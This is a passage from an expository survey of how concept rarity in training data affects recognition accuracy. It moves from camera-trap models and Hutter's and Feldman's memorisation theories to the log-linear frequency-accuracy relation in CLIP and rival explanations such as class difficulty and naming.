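Accuracy varied widely among these nine species. The model recognised 88% of coyotes and 77% of black bears, but only 22% of striped skunks, and none of the 63 horses or 427 wild turkeys. It labelled 28 of the horses as domestic cows and 19 as red deer, both of which are frequent classes in NACTI. The turkeys fit this pattern less clearly, because the model labelled 113 of them as wild boar, another frequent class, but gave 193 the correct but vague label "unidentified bird".

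Liu and Burghardt attribute these failures to both rarity and changed conditions. Many of the training pictures of horses are blurred or show only part of the animal, and many of the test pictures are infrared shots taken at night. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, but another of its results suggests that changed conditions alone can cause such failures. On a third collection, taken by other cameras in Missouri, the model recognised only 0.05% of wild boar, although wild boar is one of NACTI's five head classes, with many thousands of pictures.

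Liu and Burghardt suggest that LDAM contributed to the failure on wild boar by restricting the frequent classes in favour of the rare ones. Their figures only weakly support this. LDAM scored higher than the ordinary penalty on the Missouri pictures, even though red deer and wild boar, both frequent classes, feature prominently in that collection. The scores were 38.95% for LDAM and 33.50% for the ordinary penalty without the schedule that lowered the learning rate during training, and 35.71% and 31.91% with it.

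### Hutter's model of learning at first sight

These experiments show that rarity lowers accuracy, but they don't explain why accuracy improves at the rate it does as pictures are added. The simplest explanation is that a model can only recognise what its training data happened to include. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) turns this idea into a deliberately crude mathematical model. Each training example is a random draw from a set of separate items, in which a particular item comes up with probability p. The learner stores every item it draws with its label, then answers correctly for all stored items and incorrectly for the rest.

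The chance of missing the item in one draw is 1 − p, so the chance of missing it in all n draws is (1 − p)^n. This gives

expected accuracy on the item = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a large dataset, the result depends almost entirely on the expected count, np. If an item has a probability p of one in a million and the dataset has n = 1 million examples, the expected count is 1.

| Expected count | Expected accuracy |
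|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 10 | over 99.99% |

The 63% is an average over many items with an expected count of 1. In any one dataset, the learner has either stored a given item or not. The first tenfold increases in expected count greatly raise the chance that the learner has stored an item, but later ones add almost nothing, because it has almost certainly stored the item already and cannot learn it any better.

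Real classes need far more examples than Hutter's formula predicts. The formula gives almost 100% accuracy for an expected count of ten, but the eBird model was only 33% accurate with ten pictures of each of 1,000 species. This gap makes more sense if a class contains many items. A bird of a single species can be perched, flying, half hidden by leaves, young or moulting, and ten pictures will miss most of the less common cases.

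Hutter also worked out the error over a whole collection of items. An item contributes to the error if it never came up in training and then comes up in the test, so the expected error is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all items. Most of this sum comes from items with a probability near 1/n. Much more common items are almost certainly in the training data already, and much rarer ones seldom come up in the test. If the probability of the item at rank i is proportional to 1/i^(α+1), then for large n

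expected error is proportional to 1/n^β, where β = α / (1 + α)

If error halves with each tenfold increase in data, β is 0.30 and α is therefore 0.43. Hutter's model would reproduce this rate, the slowest typical improvement in the eBird experiments, if the varieties of picture within a species had shares proportional to 1/rank^1.43. This distribution is plausible, but nobody has counted the varieties, and many other theories could produce the same curve. The model also leaves out generalisation, because its learner stores only exact items and gains nothing from similar ones, whereas the eBird networks clearly did.

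### Feldman's case for memorising rare examples

In Hutter's model, a learner can only memorise examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asked whether memorising is still necessary for a learner that can do more. Neural networks often fit their training labels almost perfectly, including the labels of odd pictures and labels that are wrong. Feldman argued that this is necessary when learning from data with a long tail, although textbook theory treats it as a fault because fitting a wrong label cannot help on new data.

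The argument has three premises. First, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, many of them rare. Images of birds, for example, include close-ups, birds in foliage and birds against the sky. Second, the learner starts without information about how common each subpopulation is. Third, the learner cannot classify a subpopulation reliably until it has trained on at least one example from it, and that one example noticeably improves its accuracy on the rest of the subpopulation.

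A picture that resembles nothing else in a training set of n examples may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/n. In that case, a test set of the same size may contain several similar pictures, and memorising this one will help the learner classify them. The picture may instead be an outlier that will almost never recur, and then memorising it doesn't help. The learner cannot tell which is true from a single example. If the distribution has a long tail, subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n make up a substantial part of the data, and a learner that ignores every isolated example will lose accuracy on all of them. The best strategy is then to memorise the isolated examples, including the outliers. The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled pictures, provided that the label on an isolated picture is more likely to be right than wrong.

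Feldman calculated how much not memorising increases error in one case, with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these isolated examples adds roughly 7 percentage points. The increase would be negligible if no subpopulations had frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

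To test the theory, one has to measure memorisation. Feldman defined it for a training picture x as

memorisation = chance of labelling x correctly after training with x − chance of labelling x correctly after training without x

If a network labels a picture correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 15% of the time when trained without it, the picture's memorisation score is 0.80. A typical picture scores close to 0, because the network can learn to label it from the other pictures. The *influence* of a training picture on a test picture is how much more often the network labels the test picture correctly when the training picture is in its training data.

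Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training pictures. Any given picture was therefore in the training data of about 1,400 networks and missing from about 600, and Feldman and Zhang compared the accuracy of these two groups. They could use the same 2,000 networks for every picture, whereas removing each picture in turn would have required millions of training runs. They also trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes.

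The theory predicts that accuracy on many test pictures will depend on a single memorised training picture. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test pictures from the same class in which the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test pictures that depended on a memorised training picture | 1,462 | 888 |
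| Share of the test set | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| Of these, the number that depended on only one | 1,298 | 774 |

They then removed all the influential training pictures from CIFAR-100, at most about 2% of the training set, and trained new networks. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 dependent test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. So the memorised pictures helped with a few similar test pictures and hardly affected the rest, as the theory predicts.

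When the influence was above 40 points, the two pictures in a pair were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, so the network was benefiting from careless collection rather than from a rare subpopulation. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar objects in different photographs. The experiment also never identified or counted the subpopulations, which is a more basic limitation. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also questions how far theoretical results that depend on such specific assumptions apply to typical datasets.

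Even so, the experiment is good evidence that rarity can matter within a class. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 have roughly equal numbers of pictures per class, so differences in class frequency cannot explain why some test pictures depended on a single training picture. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of features.

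Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorisation happens. They took embeddings from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the final layer on random 70% subsets. Just 38 training pictures then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network, so most of the memorisation had happened in the embeddings. This helps to explain why Kang and colleagues could do so much by correcting the final layer. Their network had already trained on the rare pictures, and its embeddings contained some information from them. Correcting the final layer cannot supply information about a subpopulation missing from the training data.

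### Threshold frequencies in language models

Hutter and Feldman both assume that one example can be enough. Language models, which learn from text alone, can fail to learn a fact even after thousands of repetitions. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and tested whether models trained on the mixture could complete facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers) learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the text, but got 80% of the facts right when they made up 40%.

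More training did not remove the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 70 million parameters, on a mixture containing 20% biographies. Its accuracy was still near zero after it had processed each biography about 3,000 times.

One explanation is the model's limited capacity. Training reduces the average error over all the text, so a model that cannot store everything will store whatever reduces that error most. Learning a fact helps in proportion to how often the fact comes up. If the fact is too rare, the model reduces its error more by using the same capacity for general patterns in web text. On this account, whether the model learns a fact depends on the fact's share of the training text, not on the number of times it appears.

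The explanation predicts that a model can learn more facts from fewer biographies, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this. When they kept 56% of the biographies and repeated them more often, accuracy over the full set rose from near zero to about 40%, but when they kept 62.5%, it was near zero again. The explanation also predicts that larger models will have lower thresholds. In their measurements, the threshold frequency was proportional to 1/(model size)^1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts that were roughly 14 times as rare.

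An image recogniser also has limited capacity, so it could have a similar threshold, but the eBird results show no sign of one. When every species had ten pictures, each species made up 0.1% of the training data. After Van Horn and Perona added nearly 10,000 pictures to each of ten head species, each tail species' share fell to 0.009%, yet tail accuracy rose slightly, from 33.2% to 34.8%. That network had 27 million parameters for only 1,000 species and had already trained on ImageNet, so it may never have run short of capacity. A model that has to learn many thousands of concepts from web pictures might run short.

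## The log-linear relation between concept frequency and accuracy

In the eBird experiments, Van Horn and Perona chose how many pictures of each species the network would train on. This is rarely practical for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, so researchers usually compare concepts within one dataset instead.

Udandarao and colleagues found that accuracy rises with frequency in a regular way, which they call *log-linear*:

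accuracy = a + b log10(frequency)

Accuracy is the percentage of a concept's test pictures that the model classifies correctly. Frequency is the number of matched pairs, which have the concept in both the picture and the caption. Log10(frequency) is 2 for 100 pairs and 3 for 1,000. The slope b is the number of percentage points gained with each tenfold increase in frequency. The intercept a is the line's accuracy for a concept with a single pair, because log10(1) is 0.

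If b is 10, adding 90 pairs for a concept that has 10 raises accuracy by 10 points, but the same gain takes 9,000 more pairs for a concept that already has 1,000.

### Ten models and four datasets

Udandarao and colleagues tested ten CLIP models, each trained on CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M or LAION-400M. They used 17 classification tests, including ImageNet and tests of scenes, actions, flowers, textures and aircraft, and two retrieval tests, in which the model searches for the picture that matches a caption or the caption for a picture. Their main measure for retrieval was Recall@10, the share of searches that put the right item among the top ten results.

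They then sorted the concepts into bins by frequency, averaged the scores in each bin, and dropped bins with very few concepts. Their supplement gives classification accuracy for bins that each span a tenfold range of frequency. The table shows the results for ViT-B-16, which processes images as a grid of small patches. It is the only network of that kind they tested on all four datasets. The last column gives the slope of the best-fitting line, with each bin placed at its midpoint on the logarithmic scale.

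| Training dataset | 1–10 pairs | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% | 9.2 |
| CC-12M | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 10.8 |
| YFCC-15M | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% | 7.2 |
| LAION-400M | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% | 6.0 |

For CC-12M, the line is

accuracy = 18.5 + 10.8 log10(frequency)

The line gives an accuracy of 40.1% for a concept with 100 matched pairs and 50.9% for one with 1,000. Doubling the frequency adds about 3 points. The line passes within 3 points of all four bin averages, and the correlation between accuracy and log frequency is 0.99. Because this correlation is between bin averages, it does not show how well frequency predicts accuracy on a single concept.

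In nine of the ten models, accuracy rises least between the two lowest-frequency bins. Counting errors may be responsible, since a few wrong tags distort a count of five much more than a count of 5,000.

The trend also appeared in the retrieval tests, with different prompts, and in models trained with SLIP and CyCLIP, two variants of CLIP's training method. Images from 24 image-generation models also got higher automated scores for visual appeal when the concepts in the prompt were more frequent in the training data, although human ratings followed this trend less consistently.

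### What a count does not determine

Accuracy for concepts with the same count can differ widely between datasets. The LAION-400M model scored 52.1% on concepts with only 1 to 10 matched pairs, while the CC-3M model scored 39.2% on concepts with 1,000 to 10,000. Missed matches may explain part of this gap, because a concept with a count of five in LAION-400M could have hundreds of usable pairs. The rest of the dataset probably also helps the model recognise rare concepts. The eBird network embedded rare species better after training on more pictures of frequent ones, and a CLIP model may learn much of what it needs to recognise a rare snake from common snakes.

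The values of a and b have to be fitted separately for each model, so frequency is better at predicting which concepts a given model will misclassify most often than at predicting its actual accuracy on them.

Larger models seem to raise the intercept a and leave the slope b almost unchanged. Among the models trained on LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 has nearly three times as many parameters as ViT-B-32 and was about 12 points more accurate in every bin, but its slope was 5.9, compared with 6.1 for the smaller model. If limited capacity were the main obstacle to learning rare concepts, as it seemed to be for facts in Gu and colleagues' language models, the larger model should have gained most on the rarest concepts. Udandarao and colleagues list the effect of model size on the slope as an open question, and a comparison on one dataset is not enough to answer it.

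### The dip at the highest frequencies

Classification accuracy dips slightly for the most frequent concepts in CC-3M and CC-12M, those with more than 10,000 matched pairs. In an appendix, Udandarao and colleagues suggest that the dip occurs because many of these concepts have ambiguous or broad names.

An ambiguous class name makes a poor prompt. Captions that contain "watch" may come with pictures of wristwatches or of people watching a match, and the model learns one text embedding for the word from all of them. That embedding is probably further from the embeddings of wristwatch pictures than if the word had only one meaning. The main results come from prompts containing only the class name, which give the model no context to tell the meanings apart.

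A broad name like "dog" covers breeds that look very different from each other, so accuracy depends heavily on which dogs the test includes. Models also have difficulty choosing between "dog" and the name of a breed if a test offers both.

The confidence intervals are wider at high frequencies than at moderate ones, which fits this explanation. But this could also be because a long-tailed dataset has few very frequent concepts to average. Some of the frequent concepts listed in the appendix, such as "cucumber", "laptop" and "jeep", are neither ambiguous nor especially broad. The explanation is plausible for part of the dip, but Udandarao and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis.

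### Replications and larger datasets

Parashar and colleagues independently found the same trend on ImageNet and eight other tests, using caption counts instead of matched counts. They also compared a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M with one trained on LAION-2B, a dataset about five times as large. The tail is again the rarest 20% of each test's classes.

| Training dataset | ImageNet head | ImageNet tail | Head, average of nine tests | Tail, average of nine tests |
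|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 64.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 52.5% |
| LAION-2B | 68.0% | 61.0% | 68.6% | 58.4% |

These figures allow a rough check of the log-linear relation. If both collections have the same mix of concepts, every concept is about five times as frequent in the larger one. Accuracy on each concept should then rise by b × log10(5), or about 0.7b, which is 4.3 points for ViT-B-32, with its slope of 6.1.

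The actual gain on ImageNet, averaged over all classes, was 3.7 points, fairly close to the prediction. But the relation predicts equal gains for head and tail classes, and the tail gained 5.8 points while the head gained 3.2. Head classes may have gained less because they were already closer to the highest score possible with ImageNet's mislabelled pictures. The two training runs may also have differed in more than their data.

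Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the line has to flatten somewhere. It flattens in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, a 2025 follow-up that shares three authors with the study by Udandarao and colleagues. The follow-up predicts whether a model will succeed on each retrieval query, without averaging concepts in bins. Most queries involve several objects, so the predictor is the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. For two objects with 100 and 10,000 matched pairs, the geometric mean is 1,000.

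Recall rose with this mean for every model tested. The rise was close to a straight line but levelled off for the best models as their recall approached 100%. The follow-up uses the original study's counting method, so any systematic errors in the counts would affect both studies.

### Removing pictures that resemble the test

A frequent concept is more likely than a rare one to have a training picture almost identical to a test picture. Models could therefore do well on frequent concepts by matching near-copies, without learning much about the concepts in general.

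Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by embedding the training and test pictures with a CLIP model and comparing the embeddings by cosine similarity. This measure reflects both what a picture shows and its style. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of sketches of ImageNet's classes, similarity predicted accuracy well. CLIP was right on 35% of the sketches whose closest training picture had a similarity of 0.38, and on up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training data.

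To find out how much such pictures contribute, they removed them and trained new models. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates and near-duplicates, and added ImageNet's own training pictures. ImageNet served as the standard for how similar a training picture could be to a test picture. The procedure was:

1. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity.
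2. Remove every LAION picture that is more similar to the test picture than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model on what remains.

For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a test sketch of a fox has a similarity of 0.6, a LAION fox sketch with a similarity of 0.8 is removed and one with 0.5 is kept. No remaining LAION picture is then closer to a test picture than the closest ImageNet picture is.

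For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. Accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, a relative loss of 10.8%. For ImageNet-R, a test of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, it removed 5.7 million pictures. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues report as a relative loss of 4.8%. On four other tests based on ImageNet, the loss was under 2%.

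These losses are small. Based on how models trained only on ImageNet usually perform, Mayilvahanan and colleagues would have expected a score of about 14% on the sketches, but their model still reached 44.8%. Training on pictures that closely resemble the test pictures therefore helps CLIP but explains only a small part of its accuracy. The experiment's main weakness is that it relies on a CLIP model to judge similarity, and that model may have missed some pictures that people would call near-copies.

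Udandarao and colleagues used a less precise version of the method to test the log-linear relation. They removed the 50 million pictures in LAION-200M most similar to the test pictures, counted the concepts in the other 150 million, and evaluated a ViT-B-32 model trained on them. Removing the pictures lowered accuracy substantially, but accuracy still increased with the log of concept frequency in both classification and retrieval.

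This makes it unlikely that near-copies produce the relation, at least for ImageNet. The control is weaker for the other tests because, according to the supplement, the ranking used only ImageNet's validation pictures. Near-copies of pictures in the aircraft or flower tests could therefore have stayed in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that the effect of this kind of removal depended on the test. Removing pictures similar to ImageNet or ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-like tests, but in several cases raised it on two tests of handwritten and house-number digits.

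The control also doesn't separate frequency from similarity in general, and perhaps no control could. In Feldman's account, more training pictures of a concept help because at least one is more likely to belong to the same subpopulation as the test picture. If so, frequency improves accuracy partly by making the training data more similar to the test.

### Training on synthetic pictures

Concepts that are rare in one web dataset tend to be rare in the others, so the four datasets are not independent tests of the relation. Concepts that people rarely photograph may also share some other property that makes them hard to recognise. If so, accuracy would rise with web frequency in every dataset even if frequency had no effect.

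Udandarao and colleagues therefore tested a ViT-B-16 model trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million artificial pictures with artificial captions. The dataset's makers chose the concepts deliberately, so the concepts' frequencies differ from those on the web. Accuracy again rose with log frequency.

This is useful evidence, but the synthetic data are less independent of the web than they seem. In slides about the study, Udandarao and colleagues point out that even deliberately balanced datasets such as this one remain long-tailed. Some concepts appear under several names, and others appear in images of something else, as trees do in pictures of woodpeckers.

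The synthetic pictures also depend on the web, because image generators learn from web pictures and may draw rare concepts badly. In a separate test of three generators, Udandarao and colleagues found the real photograph most similar to each generated picture. That photograph showed the right concept 8 to 13 percentage points less often for rare concepts than for frequent ones. CLIP would learn little about wormsnakes from badly drawn ones, and the tagger might fail to recognise them, which would lower the count. The relation between count and accuracy in the synthetic data could therefore come partly from the quality of the drawings.

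### Forty models on "Let It Wag!"

If rarity lowers accuracy, a test of only rare concepts should be hard for every model trained on web data. Udandarao and colleagues built "Let It Wag!" to check this. They collected 448 pictures of each concept from Flickr and two search engines, using only pictures dated after January 2023 to reduce overlap with existing training sets.

All 40 CLIP models tested, which were trained on web or synthetic data, did worse on "Let It Wag!" than on ImageNet. In the paper's full list of scores, the difference ranges from 11.5 to 36.8 points and exceeds 20 points for 26 of the models. The main text understates it as up to 20 points. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 model, for example, scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on "Let It Wag!".

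Larger models' scores on "Let It Wag!" were closer to their ImageNet scores. Udandarao and colleagues fitted a line with a slope of 1.58 to the high-capacity models, so a model that scored one point higher on ImageNet typically scored 1.58 points higher on "Let It Wag!". Four of the models trained on LAION-2B show the pattern.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Difference in points | Ratio of error rates |
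|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 66.6% | 41.8% | 24.8 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 75.3% | 51.0% | 24.2 | 2.0 |
| ViT-H-14 | 986 million | 77.9% | 59.0% | 18.9 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 2.5 billion | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 | 1.8 |

The largest model still made 1.8 times as many errors on "Let It Wag!" as on ImageNet, about the same ratio as the smallest (last column). The difference in percentage points shrank mainly because larger models made fewer errors on both tests.

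The choice of training data mattered about as much as model size. A ViT-B-16 model trained on DataComp scored 52.9% on "Let It Wag!", slightly more than the LAION-2B model with almost three times as many parameters. The best of the 40 models, a ViT-H-14 trained on a filtered version of DataComp, scored 71.9%.

The log-linear relation suggests that rarity does not explain the whole difference between the two tests. The median concept in "Let It Wag!" has about 98 matched pairs in LAION-400M. At that frequency, the line for the ViT-B-32 model trained on LAION-400M predicts an accuracy of about 54%. The model scored 32.9% on "Let It Wag!", which is below even its average of 46.4% on concepts with 1 to 10 matched pairs.

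"Let It Wag!" must therefore be hard for other reasons too. Many of its classes are birds, dog breeds and aircraft that closely resemble one another, such as the A300B4 and the A310. It also has 290 classes to choose from, while some of the 17 tests used to fit the line have only ten. The selection of concepts is also imperfect. It includes the ladle, the eel and the Scottish terrier, which are well known, and the tagger may have missed many pictures of them.

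Later experiments with this test give more direct evidence that frequency matters, because they vary how often rare material appears in training. In 2026, Liang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 models on equal numbers of pictures from DataComp. They chose the pictures for one model at random, and for another they took more from small clusters of similar pictures and fewer from large ones. The second model scored 10.3 points higher on "Let It Wag!" and 3.0 points higher on ImageNet. The architecture and the amount of training were the same, so the difference in sampling is the likely cause.

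In shorter training runs, Liang and colleagues also did the opposite, favouring large clusters even more than random sampling does. Accuracy fell from 13.4% to 5.1% on "Let It Wag!" and from 33.8% to 19.4% on ImageNet. These results cannot give a value for b, because clusters are not the same as concepts. But both times accuracy moved in the direction the log-linear relation predicts, and rare concepts lost a larger share of their accuracy than ImageNet's classes did.

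## Rarity, difficulty and naming as rival explanations

Models do worse on rare concepts, so it is tempting to conclude that rarity causes the failures. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Rare concepts have lower average accuracy than frequent ones.
2. The same is true of individual concepts, so frequency predicts which ones will fail.
3. Rare concepts are not harder to recognise for some other reason, such as having close lookalikes.
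4. A low score means that the model cannot recognise the thing, and not that it fails to connect the thing with the name in the prompt.

The log-linear fits are good evidence for the first premise. The other three are less secure.

### Bin averages and individual classes

Two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about how closely accuracy follows frequency. Parashar and colleagues described the correlation on ImageNet as strong. Wen, Zhao and colleagues, in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, described it as weak, although they tested the same kind of model and some of the same training datasets. Different counting methods do not explain the disagreement, because Wen and colleagues compared the two sets of counts and found that they agreed closely on every test except one of textures, whose class names are unusually ambiguous.

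Parashar and colleagues sorted classes into bins of similar frequency and plotted the average accuracy of each bin. Wen and colleagues instead compared individual classes, using Spearman's rank correlation between frequency and accuracy. It is 1 if a more frequent class always has higher accuracy and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. They calculated it for 41 public CLIP models trained on 12 million to 2.5 billion image-text pairs. The correlation was lower for CLIP than for supervised networks, and lower still for CLIP models trained on more data. When Wen and colleagues binned their own results, the rarest classes did have lower average accuracy, but accuracy varied widely within each bin.

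An invented dataset of 12 concepts shows how both descriptions can be right.

| | 100 pictures each | 1,000 pictures each | 10,000 pictures each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four concepts | 10, 30, 50, 70% | 20, 40, 60, 80% | 30, 50, 70, 90% |
| Average | 40% | 50% | 60% |

The three averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with log frequency is exactly 1. Across the 12 individual concepts, the correlation is only 0.34. If the concepts in each bin are a random sample, the general relation is roughly

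r² = b²V / (b²V + W/m)

where r is the correlation, b the slope, V the variance of log frequency, W the variance of individual accuracies around the line, and m the number of concepts in each bin. Setting m to 1 gives the correlation for individual concepts. With the slope and scatter of this example, bins of 100 concepts would give a correlation of about 0.96.

The slope is 10 points per tenfold increase with or without binning. The averages therefore predict accuracy fairly well for a large group of concepts but poorly for any single one. Frequency can have a sizable effect even when the correlation across individual classes is weak. In the example, concepts with 10,000 pictures score 20 points higher on average than concepts with 100.

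The confidence intervals that Udandarao and colleagues drew around their bin averages show how precisely each average is known, not how much the concepts within a bin differ. The intervals narrow as a bin gains concepts, even if those concepts differ widely.

### Twenty-nine nearly absent classes

The scatter can be very large. Wen and colleagues listed the 29 ImageNet classes that they found in fewer than ten YFCC-15M captions, along with the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on that dataset. Their figures are grouped by count below.

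| Captions naming the class | Classes | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 8 | 36.8% | 0% | 82% |
| 2 or 3 | 8 | 57.0% | 12% | 100% |
| 4 or 5 | 9 | 45.8% | 10% | 90% |
| 6 to 9 | 4 | 55.5% | 34% | 98% |

The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy across these 29 classes is 0.13. A low correlation is expected when the counts cover such a narrow range, but accuracy still varies widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. On the fitted line for one YFCC-15M model, accuracy rises by 7.2 points for each tenfold increase in frequency, so a difference of one standard deviation corresponds to about a ten-thousandfold difference in frequency.

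Average accuracy on these classes is also surprisingly high, at 48%. The three YFCC-15M models that Udandarao and colleagues tested scored 32 to 38% on ImageNet as a whole, though these may not be the same models. As with the zero counts for LAION-400M, some of the counts are probably much too low, and Wen and colleagues accept that their search may have missed cases. For example, they found only one caption for "potter's wheel", which the model recognised 72% of the time. Other captions may have called it a "pottery wheel" or mentioned only the potter.

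### How S-shaped curves average to a straight line

The log-linear relation suggests that each concept improves steadily as its frequency rises. But the same line could come from concepts that each improve abruptly, at different frequencies. Suppose that accuracy on a concept with n training pictures is

accuracy = n² / (n² + t²)

where t is the concept's threshold, the number of pictures at which accuracy reaches 50%. Plotted against log n, this is an S-shaped curve. It is close to 0 well below the threshold and close to 100% well above it. Here are four invented concepts whose thresholds are spaced by factors of ten.

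| Pictures | Threshold 32 | Threshold 316 | Threshold 3,162 | Threshold 31,623 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 100 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 91% | 9% | 0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 9% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 98% |

Average accuracy rises by about 25 points with each tenfold increase in pictures, but no single concept improves that steadily. Going from 100 to 1,000 pictures adds 82 points for the concept with a threshold of 316 and almost nothing for the one with a threshold of 31,623. The average follows a straight line here because of how the thresholds are distributed. At any given count, it is roughly the share of concepts whose threshold is below that count, and this share grows steadily with each tenfold increase if the thresholds are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale.

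Hutter's toy model gives an S-shaped curve for each item, so individual concepts could reasonably follow one too, but binned data cannot confirm this. A dataset normally contains each concept at only one frequency, so a plot of many concepts does not show how accuracy on any one of them changes with frequency. If the curves are S-shaped, they may help explain why the correlation weakens as datasets grow, because more classes would be past their thresholds and extra pictures would make little difference to them.

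### Rare classes with close lookalikes

Concepts could have different thresholds because some are harder to recognize than others, and rare concepts may tend to be the harder ones. In LAION-400M and the MetaCLIP data, Wen and colleagues found that the most frequent ImageNet classes included "T-shirt", "mobile phone" and "goose", while the rare ones were mostly narrowly defined living things, such as the barn spider and two fungi, the earth star and gyromitra. A barn spider has to be told apart from other spiders, but few things look like a T-shirt, so accuracy on the two would probably differ even with the same number of training pictures.

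Difficulty that goes with rarity makes the measured slope too steep. If accuracy depends on both, then

measured slope = true slope + d × g

where d is the accuracy lost with each step up in difficulty, and g is how many steps harder concepts are, on average, when they are ten times rarer. Suppose that a tenfold increase in frequency really adds 4 points, each step of difficulty costs 10 points, and concepts ten times rarer are 0.4 steps harder. The measured slope is then 8 points, and half of it has nothing to do with the number of pictures.

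The rarest classes in YFCC-15M fit this explanation. The five rarest are the potter's wheel and four dog breeds: the Sussex spaniel (22%), the curly-coated retriever (6%), the kuvasz (48%) and the Dandie Dinmont terrier (20%). Each of the five has at most one matching caption, but the dogs must also be distinguished from dozens of other breeds in ImageNet. Five classes are too few to prove anything, especially with such unreliable caption counts.

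Wen and colleagues measured how far apart the classes' image embeddings were. In models trained on 12 or 15 million image-text pairs, the classes with low accuracy were poorly separated from most other classes. In models trained on at least 400 million pairs, the low-accuracy classes were close to only a few others, so these models' remaining failures were mainly confusions between similar-looking classes.

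This does not rule out rarity, because lookalikes may need more pictures. When Van Horn and Perona raised the number of training pictures from 10 to 100 for each of 1,000 bird species, accuracy more than doubled, although the species looked as similar as before. Wen and colleagues also found that, for large CLIP models, the correlation between frequency and accuracy remained higher on tests of birds, flowers and satellite pictures than on most other tests they tried. Frequency may matter most where concepts are hard to tell apart, or where a model can learn little about them from the rest of its data.

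ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and Wen and colleagues point out that some confusions between such classes will remain however much data a model trains on. Even a network trained on ImageNet's roughly balanced data can do much better on some classes than on others, so they suspect that many of CLIP's failures are caused by ambiguous classes and differences in difficulty between classes.

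Such a network can also be used to measure difficulty. It was trained on about the same number of pictures of each class, so if it fails on the same classes as CLIP, their rarity on the web cannot be the only reason CLIP fails on them. Comparing CLIP with another model trained on web data is less informative, because the same concepts tend to be rare in both models' training data. Both could fail on the same classes simply because neither had enough pictures of them.

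### Changing the name without changing the model

In zero-shot classification, a model can fail on a class because the class name is a poor prompt. Parashar and colleagues tested this with REAL-Prompt, which uses their caption search to replace each class name with the synonym that appears most often in the training captions. The method discards any synonym whose text embedding is closer to another class name than to the original. ChatGPT suggested "big cat" as a synonym for "tiger", for example, but a model could confuse "big cat" with ImageNet's "tabby cat".

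The method was applied to a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M. Only the text of the prompts changed, while the model's weights, the test images and the counts of training images stayed the same.

| Test | Class name alone | OpenAI's templates | Templates with the most frequent synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60.7% | 62.9% | 63.6% |
| Flowers | 63.8% | 68.0% | 76.6% |
| Cars | 78.1% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
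| Aircraft | 12.6% | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| Pets | 83.3% | 86.7% | 88.8% |
| Food | 80.1% | 80.9% | 81.0% |
| Textures | 48.8% | 54.5% | 59.9% |
| Satellite pictures | 28.6% | 51.5% | 57.5% |
| Average | 57.0% | 62.6% | 66.0% |

Better wording doubled the model's accuracy on satellite pictures. Its picture embeddings must therefore have already distinguished many of these scenes, but the model failed to identify them when given only the class names. A low score for a class like "herbaceous vegetation" is thus weak evidence that a model has not learned what such land looks like from above.

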